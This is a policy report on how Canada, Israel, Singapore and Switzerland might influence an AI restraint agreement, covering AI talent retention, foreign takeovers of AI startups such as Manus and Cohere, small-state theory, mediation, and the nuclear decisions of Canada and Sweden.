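### Do retention schemes work?

Canada has the best-known scheme. In 2017 the government paid CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to create the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. A chair gives a researcher at least five years of funding and a connection to one of three national institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Holders can also work part-time for companies, including foreign ones. The scheme would probably lose many of them to Google if it made them choose between Google and a university.

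The evidence that Canada's AI chairs programme works is weak. Canada had a net inflow of AI researchers around 2020, which fits the programme's timing, but the United States was restricting immigration in the same years. Ottawa renewed the programme in 2021, and by 2025 more researchers were leaving than arriving. More than 120 people have held chairs, about 0.4 percent of the researchers Zeki counts in Canada, so the chairs alone could hardly change the national total. Their larger effect would come through the students whom those professors attract and train. The number of professors who accepted chairs doesn't show how many would have stayed without them. A fair test would compare chair holders with candidates who narrowly missed out, and check where both groups and their students worked five years later.

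An academic chair also doesn't give a researcher access to compute. For someone who wants to train large models and publish everything, time on the Swiss supercomputer Alps may be a better reason to stay than a higher salary, because few companies would allow that.

### What is talent worth in a negotiation?

In his RSIS commentary, Wu argues that small states gain bargaining power by making themselves hard to replace in infrastructure, capital and talent. The deeper their role, the more a large power stands to lose by coercing them. The argument is more convincing for cables and data centres than for people. A government can threaten to close a port, but it can't credibly threaten to withhold researchers who are free to leave. Canada's constitution gives every citizen the right to leave the country. Canada, Israel and Switzerland are also parties to the United Nations covenant that protects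 this right with narrow exceptions. Singapore has not joined it, but an exit ban would deter the foreigners it wants to recruit.

Governments have more control over work done on their own territory. If Switzerland joined an agreement banning certain research, it could order Google's Zurich staff to stop. Google could then offer them jobs in California, unless the United States had accepted the same ban. A country that restricts research before the United States does could therefore lose many of its best researchers without slowing the research much. A cap on large training runs carries less of this risk because few people in these countries do such runs now.

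Supplying inspectors is a more realistic use of talent. Zeki counts about 53,000 AI authors and inventors in the four countries, so an inspectorate of 300 would need fewer than one in 150 of them. It would be harder to find people with first-hand knowledge of frontier training runs. Most of those people have worked for American companies, and they may still own shares or be bound by confidentiality agreements. Chinese officials might not regard a Swiss engineer with ten years at Google as neutral. Governments could pay for training and for secondments to testing bodies, and recruit returning emigrants. According to interface, the share of US workers switching to a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent by 2025. These are presumably percentages of people changing jobs, since far fewer than 6 percent of American workers emigrate in a year.

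These countries can also offer scientific authority. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, seven had authors in Switzerland, six in Singapore and five in Canada, against 46 for the United States and 41 for China. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each. Canada's influence depends more on individuals. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. Yoshua Bengio, who built his career in Montreal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that many governments support. His safety non-profit, LawZero, now has public funding.

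Neither Hinton nor Bengio speaks for the Canadian government, and eminent scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yann LeCun, who worked under Hinton in Toronto and shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, has long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. If a government bases its case for restraint on Hinton's reputation, opponents are likely to cite LeCun's.

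## Who controls an AI startup after a foreign company buys it?

The foreign offices described in the last section often began as local startups that a larger company bought. In most of these deals, the engineers stayed in Israel or Canada, but the buyer decided what they worked on. The host government could still tax the office and enforce its laws there, but the company could no longer make promises independently of its foreign owner. Manus, a startup that moved from China to Singapore, is the exception, because the Chinese government forced its American buyer to give it up.

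### What a buyer gets

Shares carry votes, so whoever holds most of them can appoint the directors, close a product or sell the company again. Intellectual property, such as patents and copyright, can be transferred separately from the shares. Microsoft bought the Israeli software company Gteko for $90 million in 2006, then moved Gteko's technology to itself and declared it worth about $27 million. An Israeli court ruled in 2017 that this figure was far too low, since the staff had also moved to Microsoft and little of Gteko remained. The dispute was about tax, but a foreign buyer could do the same in any country, leaving behind a registered company with no technology or staff.

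A model's weights, its parameters after training, are the easiest part of an AI startup to move. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of the larger Apertus takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could send abroad in about 19 minutes. Customers may also hold copies, and nobody can recall weights that a company has published.

A startup's staff can resign, so a buyer usually pays them bonuses to stay. Its offices and computers are harder to move, and the host state can inspect them or shut them down.

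The last part of control is legal jurisdiction, the power to issue binding orders. Several governments can have jurisdiction over one startup. The host state can give orders to people on its territory. The parent company's home state can give orders to the parent, which then instructs its subsidiary. Another state may have jurisdiction through the founders' citizenship or through the chips and models the product depends on.

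Contracts offer little protection against such orders. In April 2026 Singapore's Parliament heard that foreign laws could override contracts protecting government data (The Online Citizen, *Foreign laws may override contracts protecting Singapore government data, Parliament told*, 2026). The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic likewise overrode contracts with paying customers abroad. According to an AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026), the European Union regained access only in September, after months of negotiation. The report presumably means access to Mythos, since Fable had returned in July.

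### Seven deals

Prices are in US dollars. Where the table says "reported", the figure comes from the press and not from the companies.

| Startup | Buyer | Announced | Price | What stayed in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNresearch (Canada) | Google | March 2013 | $44 million, reported | Geoffrey Hinton's university post |
| Maluuba (Canada) | Microsoft | January 2017 | Not disclosed | A research lab in Montreal |
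| Habana Labs (Israel) | Intel | December 2019 | About $2 billion | Engineers and local managers |
| Element AI (Canada) | ServiceNow | November 2020 | About $230 million | A research lab in Montreal |
| Run:ai (Israel) | Nvidia | April 2024 | $700 million, reported | The engineering team |
| Deci (Israel) | Nvidia | Spring 2024 | $300 million, reported | The research team |
| Manus (Singapore) | Meta | December 2025 | About $2 billion, reported | The whole company, after China undid the sale |

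DNNresearch, the three-person Toronto company behind AlexNet, had no product and no revenue. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and the British startup DeepMind bid for it in an auction, which Hinton stopped at $44 million because he preferred Google. Google acquired the code along with the people, so the Computer History Museum in California needed Google's permission to publish the original AlexNet program and did not release it until 2025.

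Maluuba, which worked on language understanding, became Microsoft's research lab in Montreal, and Microsoft promised to double the lab's size. Element AI had raised about $257 million from investors, including the Quebec government and the province's public pension fund, but it was still sold to ServiceNow, a Californian software company, for less than it had raised. ServiceNow kept most of the researchers and wound down most of the business with existing customers.

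Habana designed chips for training and running AI models. Within two months of buying it, Intel dropped its own competing Nervana chips in favour of Habana's, so for a while an Israeli team strongly influenced an American company's strategy. Intel later shifted its plans away from Habana's Gaudi line, and nobody in Israel could veto the change.

Nvidia's purchases were smaller but more relevant to a treaty. Run:ai's software divides a cluster of chips among many jobs and tracks which chips each job is using. Inspectors checking whether a data centre was hiding a large training run would need records of that kind. Nvidia has since published part of the code for anyone to use or study, but it controls the rest. Deci worked on making trained models smaller and faster without losing much accuracy. Its researchers continued that work in Israel, now on models that Nvidia releases.

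### How China undid the Manus sale

Manus sells an AI agent, software that carries out tasks, such as sorting job applications, with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff there and became a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

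The American inquiry came before Meta's purchase and concerned an earlier investment. In May 2025 Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, whether new restrictions on American funding of Chinese AI applied to a $75 million investment it had led in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers thought they did not. Manus built its agent on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others instead of training its own, and its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, with staff in four countries. The Treasury does not appear to have announced a finding, but its *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act* has since proposed updating the programme that imposes the restrictions.

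China's review had a much clearer result. Several Chinese regulators began examining Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, and in March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal, which had already closed. The commission gave no further public explanation, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*. It acted through the office that reviews foreign investment in China, which implies that it still regarded Manus as Chinese.

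*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August Manus told some users that it would delete whatever they had created since 29 December, the day Meta announced the purchase. It became independent again on 1 September under its founders. Market sources cited in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) put the buy-back at $2 billion and named the Chinese investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan among the buyers. If they are right, Meta recovered roughly what it had paid. Soon afterwards, *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*, in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reported that the company was hiring a team for the Chinese market it had left.

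Singapore stayed out of the dispute. In July its government said that nobody had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a Caixin headline. A month later a member of Parliament asked how Singapore protected local companies from foreign overreach. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong did not mention Manus in his answer, *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (Gan, 2026). He said that no state may enforce its laws in Singapore without consent, and that companies should obey the laws of every place where they operate.

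China could get what it wanted without breaking that rule, because it didn't need to send an official to Singapore. Two founders were in China and could not leave, so the company's Singapore address did little to protect it. Meta also had reason to avoid a fight, since advertisers in China brought it about $18 billion in 2024. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that new Chinese rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. These rules may make it harder for other Chinese startups to take the same route.

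### Laws that could stop a sale

Canada has the strongest law of the four. Under the Investment Canada Act, a minister must find that a large foreign takeover is of "net benefit" to Canada. In 2025 the threshold for a private buyer from a trade partner such as the United States was C$2.079 billion, far above the roughly C$300 million for Element AI. The government can also review a foreign investment of any size on national-security grounds, and its guidelines list AI as a sensitive technology. It can impose conditions, block the deal or order the buyer to sell the company.

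No publicly known order under the act has stopped the purchase of a Canadian AI developer. The closest precedent is from 2008, when Canada refused to let the American company Alliant Techsystems buy the space business of MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates for C$1.3 billion. Taxpayers had helped pay for the company's Radarsat-2 satellite, which watches the Arctic, and critics feared that the sale would give the US government control over its images. The Canadian government acted on this worry about jurisdiction, which AI now raises too, even though the buyer was from an allied country.

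Israel relies more on a fee. The Israel Innovation Authority gives research grants to companies, and a company that accepts one needs approval to move the resulting know-how abroad, even years later. A foreigner can buy the shares without moving the know-how, but must agree to respect the conditions. If the know-how does leave, the payment is roughly:

sale price × (grants received ÷ total investment in the company)

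The rules cap this payment at six times the grants plus interest, or three times if the company keeps at least three quarters of its research jobs in Israel for three years. A hypothetical startup that received $2 million in grants out of $100 million in total investment and sold for $700 million would owe $14 million under the formula. The cap would reduce that to $12 million before interest, or $6 million if the jobs stay. Even $12 million is under 2 percent of the price. No AI acquisition is publicly known to have failed over this payment, and startups that never took a grant owe nothing. The lower cap may help explain why buyers keep Israeli teams, though the shortage of good engineers elsewhere probably matters more. Israel also created an advisory committee on foreign investment in 2019, but it deals with regulated sectors such as communications and finance, not most startups.

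Competition authorities can also stop a merger, but they consider whether it would harm competition, not where the technology ends up. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai did not need European approval because Run:ai earned too little in Europe, but Italy's authority referred it to the European Commission, which cleared it without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia completed the purchase eight months after announcing it. Merger review has delayed AI deals in these countries but has not, on the public record, blocked one. However, a Chinese review in which Israel had no say ended Intel's planned $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, because the regulator had not approved the deal by the August 2023 deadline.

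Singapore has had a law on significant investments since 2024, but the companies it first designated were mostly in defence and oil. Switzerland's parliament passed an investment-screening law in December 2025 that covers only buyers controlled by foreign states, so it would not apply to Google or Nvidia. The Swiss language model Apertus is less exposed to a foreign takeover than a startup, since the public institutions that built it have no shares to sell.

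### Cohere, the company Canada wants to keep

The Canadian government is paying in advance to keep Cohere in Canada. On 29 October 2026, it promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return. The company will keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. By 2030, it will also create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional Canadian computing infrastructure.

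A state-owned company, the Canada Development Investment Corporation, will invest in Cohere in stages. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, would not disclose the terms but said that "jobs and revenue targets are key", according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*.

Cohere is trying to raise up to C$7 billion, which would value it at C$35.7 billion (Cohere, 2026). If it reaches that target, the government's C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 percent of the company. In BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*, Solomon says the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". But an ordinary 4.5 percent holding doesn't give control of a company, and the government has not announced a board seat or special voting rights. Any protection it has comes from the conditions and from its power to refuse a sale under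 the Investment Canada Act. A takeover at C$35.7 billion would be about seventeen times the 2025 threshold, so the minister would have to approve it.

Foreign investors remain important to Cohere. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, leads the funding round. Nvidia and Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, are investing again, and Bullhound Capital of Luxembourg is joining. American chipmaker AMD and software company Salesforce were among the investors in August 2025, when Cohere was valued at $6.8 billion, according to Verdict's *Cohere raises $500m at $6.8bn valuation*. Nvidia has the most leverage of these investors because it also supplies chips Cohere needs and is subject to American export controls.

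Cohere is also a foreign buyer. In April 2026 it agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company in which Schwarz is a major shareholder. The two companies announced $600 million in financing from Schwarz at the same time (*Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026). BetaKit reported that the merger was still in its "final stages" at the end of October. The Canadian and German governments support it. According to Global News, Cohere has said that the combined company would be "anchored in" both countries. But the parent will be in Toronto, so Germany will have a laboratory with a foreign parent, as Canada has had since Google bought DNNresearch.

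None of the published conditions covers the model weights or where Cohere stores them. Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer, told BetaKit that the company is open to using computers in Europe, and Schwarz owns a cloud business that could supply them. This makes commercial sense because European customers want their data under European law, but copies of a Canadian model could then be stored on German computers, under the jurisdiction of German courts.

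The Canadian government's stake in Cohere gives it a reason to dislike a restraint agreement. Cohere says it will spend part of the new money on the infrastructure needed to train "frontier‑level enterprise models". A treaty with the low ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid much of that training, and the government would lose money as a shareholder. The revenue milestones give it another reason to dislike such a treaty. But its stake and the regular company reports it receives may make it easier to verify what Cohere trains than what a competitor trains.

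### Promising restraint for someone else's laboratory

A country that restricts research before the United States does may lose researchers, and a company can also move the work abroad without moving anyone. If Canada joined a restraint agreement without the United States, it could forbid Microsoft's Montreal lab from taking part in a large training run. Microsoft could then give the work to a team in Washington state, which could use the same code and weights.

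Inspections could put a company under conflicting legal obligations. If Israel agreed to let foreign inspectors into Nvidia's offices in Tel Aviv, American export controls would still apply to much of the technology inside. Under those controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, wherever it happens. Nvidia might then need a licence from Washington before it could show a Chinese inspector what the Israeli government had already promised to show. The American penalties for showing it without a licence could be far heavier than an Israeli fine for refusing the inspection.

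Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on nuclear material in peaceful activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". An AI agreement could likewise make both the host state and the parent company's home state responsible for a laboratory. That would work for Microsoft's lab in Montreal only if the United States also joined. Until then, a state that joins early can make reliable promises about the buildings and computers on its territory, and about companies like Cohere that answer mainly to its courts.

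Even those companies could be sold after the treaty was signed. If an American company bought Cohere a year later, it could legally acquire the weights and continue the work in the United States. The treaty would have to treat such a sale as an export and require approval for it. Canada already has the legal power to block one. Israel would probably need a new law, because at present it mostly charges a fee for transferring know-how abroad.

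## What does research on small states say about their influence?

A country that cannot train a frontier model, or stop an American owner from moving a project out of Montreal, has little direct power over AI. Political scientists have long studied how states in weak positions sometimes get what they want. They based their theories on trade, security and diplomacy, so any prediction about an AI restraint agreement is an inference. The theories also fit Canada less well than the other three countries. According to *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017), most academic definitions of a small state set the limit at 10 or 15 million inhabitants, and Canada has far more.

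### Keohane's ranking

In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), a review article about small states and alliances, the political scientist Robert Keohane ranked states by what their leaders think they can do. Leaders of a "system-determining" state believe it can shape the international system alone, perhaps decisively. Leaders of a "system-influencing" state believe it can have some effect alone, while those of a "system-affecting" state believe it needs a small group or an international organisation. Leaders of a "system-ineffectual" state expect to make no significant difference even in a group.

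*Can Canada Be Influential in a World of Great Power Politics?* (Paquin, 2020) ranks states by influence, with the United States and probably China at the top, followed by Russia, France and Britain. Paquin calls Canada "system-affecting" because it has influenced other governments mainly through coalitions and institutions. By this ranking, Canada could affect an AI agreement through the G7, while a "system-ineffectual" state would have to adapt to whatever the large powers agreed.

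Keohane drew on other scholars' books and did not test the ranking systematically. The ranking is also of little use for a country with unusual influence over one great power. *The Big Influence of Small Allies*, Keohane's 1971 article, addressed such cases. It described how allies such as Israel tried to influence the US government through individual agencies and American public opinion as well as formal diplomacy. Israel would therefore be more likely to shape an AI agreement through the US government than through the United Nations.

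### Katzenstein on adapting at home

In *Small States in World Markets*, Peter Katzenstein asked how seven small European democracies had become so rich while depending on markets they could not control. They traded too much to shut out foreign goods, and they lacked the resources to rebuild whole industries. So they let foreign competition in and compensated the people it hurt, for example with benefits or retraining, which gave those people less reason to block the next change. Business, unions and government bargained continuously over the terms, an arrangement Katzenstein called democratic corporatism.

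Katzenstein (2003) recalled comparing about two dozen policy sectors in the seven small states and five large ones, and doing several years of fieldwork in Switzerland and Austria. But all seven small states were wealthy Western European democracies. Even Switzerland fits his account imperfectly, since Mach (1999) found that its compensation mainly favoured sectors producing for the home market.

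The theory predicts that a state that depends on foreign AI will buy the technology and help its citizens adjust, without trying to stop development abroad. It would also treat a restraint agreement as an outside shock to manage. Before signing, the Swiss government would consult universities, companies and unions, and look for something to offer those who stood to lose. If a low ceiling on training compute ruled out new versions of Apertus, the universities might want a research exemption or guaranteed access to approved models. Switzerland would be slow to join because of this bargaining, and probably slow to leave as well.

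Singapore has a similar tradition of bargaining. Its National Wages Council has brought together government, employers and unions since 1972, though the government has far more control than in Katzenstein's cases. The theory applies less to Canada, where national bargaining of this kind is weak.

### Shelter from a larger power

Baldur Thorhallsson, an Icelandic political scientist, developed shelter theory largely in response to Iceland's financial crisis. In October 2008 the country's three main banks, with assets of roughly ten times its annual GDP, collapsed within about a week. Domestic bargaining could not have covered losses on that scale. Thorhallsson argued that small states need outside help to reduce risks before a crisis, absorb the shock and recover afterwards. A larger state or an institution can provide this help through military protection, loans, market access or the exchange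 of people and ideas, and in return the small state gives up some freedom of action.

Iceland's experience also shows how unreliable shelter can be. Thorhallsson and Steinsson describe how Britain and the United States gave Iceland generous economic and diplomatic benefits during the Second World War and the Cold War because they needed its location. The Americans closed their base there in 2006. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve offered emergency dollars to Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but not to Iceland. Iceland eventually borrowed from its neighbours and the International Monetary Fund.

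Protectors may also hold back their most sensitive assets. Early in the Cold War, the United States refused to share intelligence with Iceland because Iceland could not store it safely. A government asking for access to a restricted AI model could be refused for the same reason if it lacked secure data centres and trained staff.

Shelter theory predicts that a state dependent on foreign AI will look for a protector or an institution that can guarantee access. Such a state should find a restraint agreement attractive if it guarantees access, unless the state's protector opposes it. The June 2026 suspension, which cut off America's allies along with everyone else, strengthens the case for relying on an institution rather than a protector.

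The United States may be demanding more of the states it shelters. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains that Israel and Singapore joined early. The draft would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's new AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a separate agreement among middle powers. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether officials would send it.

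Singapore tries to avoid relying on one protector. RSIS reports that Singapore's openness to both American and Chinese technology firms has earned it the nickname "Digital Switzerland". This makes its behaviour harder to predict and exposes a weakness in shelter theory. If Singapore joined an agreement, a supporter of the theory could say it was seeking the other members' protection, and if it refused, that it was protecting its ties with Washington. A fair test has to name the main protector beforehand.

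### Promoting new norms

Christine Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) argues that the Scandinavian countries made up for their limited military and economic power by promoting norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave. A government first builds a good record at home, then proposes the same standard abroad and recruits other governments. As more states accept the standard, refusing it becomes more embarrassing.

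Ingebritsen based this on Scandinavian work in environmental policy, peacemaking and foreign aid. Sweden, for example, proposed the first major United Nations conference on the environment and hosted it in 1972. Sweden, Norway and Denmark also exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income for decades, but most rich countries never reached it, including many that endorsed it. Cases chosen because small states were influential cannot show how often such efforts fail. Ireland's nuclear resolutions and the landmine treaty, which Canada helped launch, allow a closer look at whether large powers follow small states' lead.

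Promoting norms requires credibility more than computing power, which helps states without frontier developers. Such a state could campaign for a rule that nobody trains a model above a certain size without outside testing, and it would be more convincing if it had already accepted the rule itself. Canada's investment in Cohere could make such a campaign awkward, because Ottawa might be asking others to limit training while paying for more of it at home. Switzerland has a good record on openness through Apertus, but publishing a model does not show that it would agree not to build one.

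Schwab and colleagues expect middle powers to have more success with arrangements that support a treaty, such as common tests and channels for reporting incidents, than with its binding limits. They do not think any of these states, acting alone, can write a treaty that constrains frontier laboratories. Governments could start on the tests and reporting channels before the United States and China agree to anything.

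### What makes a broker useful

Mediation scholars, among them Saadia Touval and William Zartman, emphasise what a broker can do for the two sides. The broker needs access to both, so that it can carry proposals neither wants to make openly. It also needs something to offer, such as a draft, technical knowledge, money or a safe place to meet. Both sides have to accept it, usually because they expect a better result with its help.

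Neutrality can make a mediator easier to accept, but it is not essential. An essay in E-International Relations traces the old idea that middle-sized states can calm conflicts because they threaten neither side. Yet the United States was Israel's main supporter when it brokered the 1978 Camp David accords between Israel and Egypt. Egypt accepted American mediation partly because Washington could get concessions from Israel, and Egypt and Israel both later received large amounts of American aid.

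Bias can even make a broker more believable. Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) uses a mathematical model to show why. Suppose a broker tells the United States that China will walk away unless the Americans make a concession. A broker who wants a deal above all would say this whether or not it was true, so the Americans learn nothing from it, but one who shares their interests would have no reason to recommend an unnecessary concession.

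By this logic, a warning from Canada might persuade the United States more than one from Switzerland. China would need to hear it from a country it trusted in the same way. Being trusted matters less when both sides can check the facts themselves, which is one reason inspections and shared technical methods are so important in an AI negotiation.

### Tommy Koh and the law of the sea

More than 150 countries took part in the United Nations conference that wrote the modern law of the sea between 1973 and 1982. One of its hardest disputes was over mining metals from the deep seabed. Developing countries wanted an international authority to share the proceeds, while industrial countries wanted secure access for their companies.

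Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador to the United Nations, took charge of negotiations on the financial terms for seabed mining in 1978. Delegates disagreed about how profitable a mine would be, so they could hardly agree on how much to tax it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of a typical mine. James Sebenius, who worked on the American delegation, describes in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) how delegates questioned the researchers and gradually came to trust their model. They could then enter a proposed fee or royalty and see how it affected a mine's returns. Koh used the results to build a compromise.

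The conference's president died in December 1980, and delegates chose Koh to replace him in March 1981. The new Reagan administration had just reopened the seabed terms, and Koh spent much of the next year trying, without success, to keep the United States in the negotiations. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Britain abstained.

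Koh met the conditions for a useful broker. Singapore was on good terms with Washington and also belonged to the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc. He knew the technical issues well and, as chairman, could offer draft texts. But Singapore had its own interests at sea. Its port depended on free passage through nearby straits, and its neighbours' waters left it almost no room for an economic zone. The other delegations accepted him anyway, perhaps because Singapore had no seabed mining industry to protect.

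A broker of an AI agreement would need an equivalent of the mining model. If American and Chinese engineers both trusted a method for estimating training compute, negotiators could argue about numbers instead of motives. AI is harder to model than mining because companies can hide the details of a training run and better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can do.

### Do great powers listen only when it suits them?

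Realists, who explain international politics mainly through power, doubt that small states change much. Their usual ancient example is Melos, an island that insisted on its independence and was destroyed by Athens. Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, also discusses a modern version of the argument by Matthias Maass, who studied which small states survived between 1648 and 2016. Maass found that survival depended overwhelmingly on the international environment, especially relations among the great powers. Long replies that the tiny principalities of 1648 have little in common with today's states, which benefit from norms against conquest and have seats in international organisations. A state can also survive without influence, so Maass's data on survival don't directly measure influence.

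The law of the sea gives realists better evidence. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the treaty's seabed mining rules to meet objections from the United States and other industrial countries. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and promised the United States a council seat if it joined. The Senate still has not approved the treaty. The United States claimed a 200-mile economic zone in 1983 and agreed to follow most of the treaty's rules on using the oceans, but it did so where the rules served its interests.

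Large powers can often accept several versions of an agreement, so whoever drafts it helps decide which version is adopted. From 1975, the committee chairmen at the UN law-of-the-sea conference wrote a single text for all delegations to negotiate from. Later changes needed broad support, so the chairmen's wording tended to survive unless many delegations objected. Timing also mattered, because a finished treaty already existed when industrial countries became more willing to compromise in the 1990s, and negotiators revised only its mining chapter.

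Long suggests judging a small state's chances by how far its goal is from the great power's current policy, how much the great power's leaders care about the issue, and whether they agree among themselves. The first two count against a restraint agreement, because it would limit an industry that Washington considers vital. But American policy is less settled than this suggests. The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 and then reversed itself, as Brookings notes, and it lifted the June 2026 order against Anthropic within three weeks. Small states might do best to have a proposal ready for the next time the policy changes.

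The four countries will not necessarily act together. Carr (2013), in *Gravitating towards cooperation*, asks why significant cooperation among middle powers is so rare when their combined weight could be large. A likely reason, given by Thorhallsson and Steinsson, is that small states have different interests and rarely form natural coalitions except on questions about size itself. The split among these four countries over the two AI texts of November 2026 fits that explanation.

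The table combines the theories with what is known about each country. The predictions are partly based on those November signatures, so the signatures cannot also confirm them. The United States is the main protector of Canada and Israel.

| | Main reasoning | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Keohane's system-affecting state; norm promotion, limited by American shelter | Proposes rules and gathers a coalition, but avoids binding limits that Washington opposes | It accepts binding limits over American objections, or leaves the initiative to others |
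| Israel | American shelter and direct influence in Washington | Waits for the United States and seeks exemptions for defence | It joins first, or opens military AI to inspectors |
| Singapore | Access to both blocs; technical expertise to offer | Hosts talks, drafts and tests, but delays any commitment that would force it to choose a side | It joins one bloc's agreement against the other, or China or the United States rejects it as a broker |
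| Switzerland | Katzenstein's bargaining at home; neutrality | Offers to host early, but joins late and seeks protection for public research | It joins quickly without concessions for its universities |

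## Why did Canada, Sweden and Switzerland not build nuclear weapons?

After 1945 Canada, Sweden and Switzerland all had scientists and industries that could have attempted a nuclear weapon. Canada relied on American weapons instead, and its forces operated some of them for twenty years. Sweden prepared to build its own bomb until the mid-1960s. By then, American fuel policy, a split in the governing party and doubts among military officers had left the project with few supporters. The Swiss government declared its support for acquiring nuclear weapons in 1958 but did little more than study them. Israel, which had similar scientific ability, hostile neighbours and no ally formally committed to its defence, built an arsenal.

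A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the type that can sustain an explosion, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically. Reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium. A country with its own uranium and heavy water could therefore make plutonium without buying enriched fuel from the United States.

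### Canada's reactors and America's warheads

In August 1942 the Canadian government agreed to host a British nuclear laboratory, which moved from Cambridge to Montreal to be nearer the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Canada also refined uranium for the Americans and sold them heavy water, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012). In September 1945 a small test reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, became the first outside the United States to sustain a chain reaction. A larger reactor, NRX, followed, and a laboratory extracted plutonium from its used fuel until 1954.

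Canada came closer than Sweden or Switzerland to having the materials for a bomb. Between 1959 and 1964, Chalk River sent the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, which the Americans blended into their military stocks. Toronto Metropolitan University gives nearly the same quantity but dates the sales from 1955 to 1976. Swedish planners allowed nine or ten kilograms per weapon, so this was enough plutonium for about 25 weapons, if its quality was high enough. Canada never set up a weapons programme, but Colbourn and Sayle write in *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?* that it still depended on nuclear weapons for its security and prepared to fight a nuclear war if necessary.

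Canadian forces had American nuclear warheads from 1964 to 1984. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons* lists 56 Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, Genie rockets for fighter aircraft, short-range artillery rockets in West Germany, and between 90 and 210 bombs for Canadian aircraft in Europe. The Americans kept custody of the warheads, and both governments had to approve their use. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker bought the missiles but could not decide whether to accept the warheads. His government fell in 1963, partly over this, and his successor, Lester Pearson, accepted them.

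The Canadian Encyclopedia says Canada is generally considered the first nation to give up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, but this description is generous because the warheads belonged to the United States and Canada stayed under American nuclear protection afterwards. Canada also got something in return for its cooperation. American bombers needed Canadian territory, and Colbourn and Sayle describe how Ottawa used this to secure regular consultation on nuclear questions well before NATO had a similar arrangement.

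Canada did not build nuclear weapons, but its technology contributed to India's first nuclear test. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor based on its own NRX reactor, and India used plutonium from it in the 1974 test. Canada decided in 1965 to export nuclear materials only for peaceful purposes, but India already had the reactor.

### Sweden's twenty years of preparation

*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) uses declassified files to reconstruct the work of FOA, the Swedish military's research institute, which began studying nuclear weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA handled the weapons research, while a government-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, was to build reactors for both electricity and weapons. The reactors would use heavy water and Swedish uranium, so that no foreign supplier could demand inspections. By 1955 FOA thought it could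 produce a weapon within about six years if it had plutonium. Jonter therefore dates Sweden's latent capability to 1955, two years earlier than the standard literature does. The plan was for 100 tactical weapons, meant mainly for use against an invading army.

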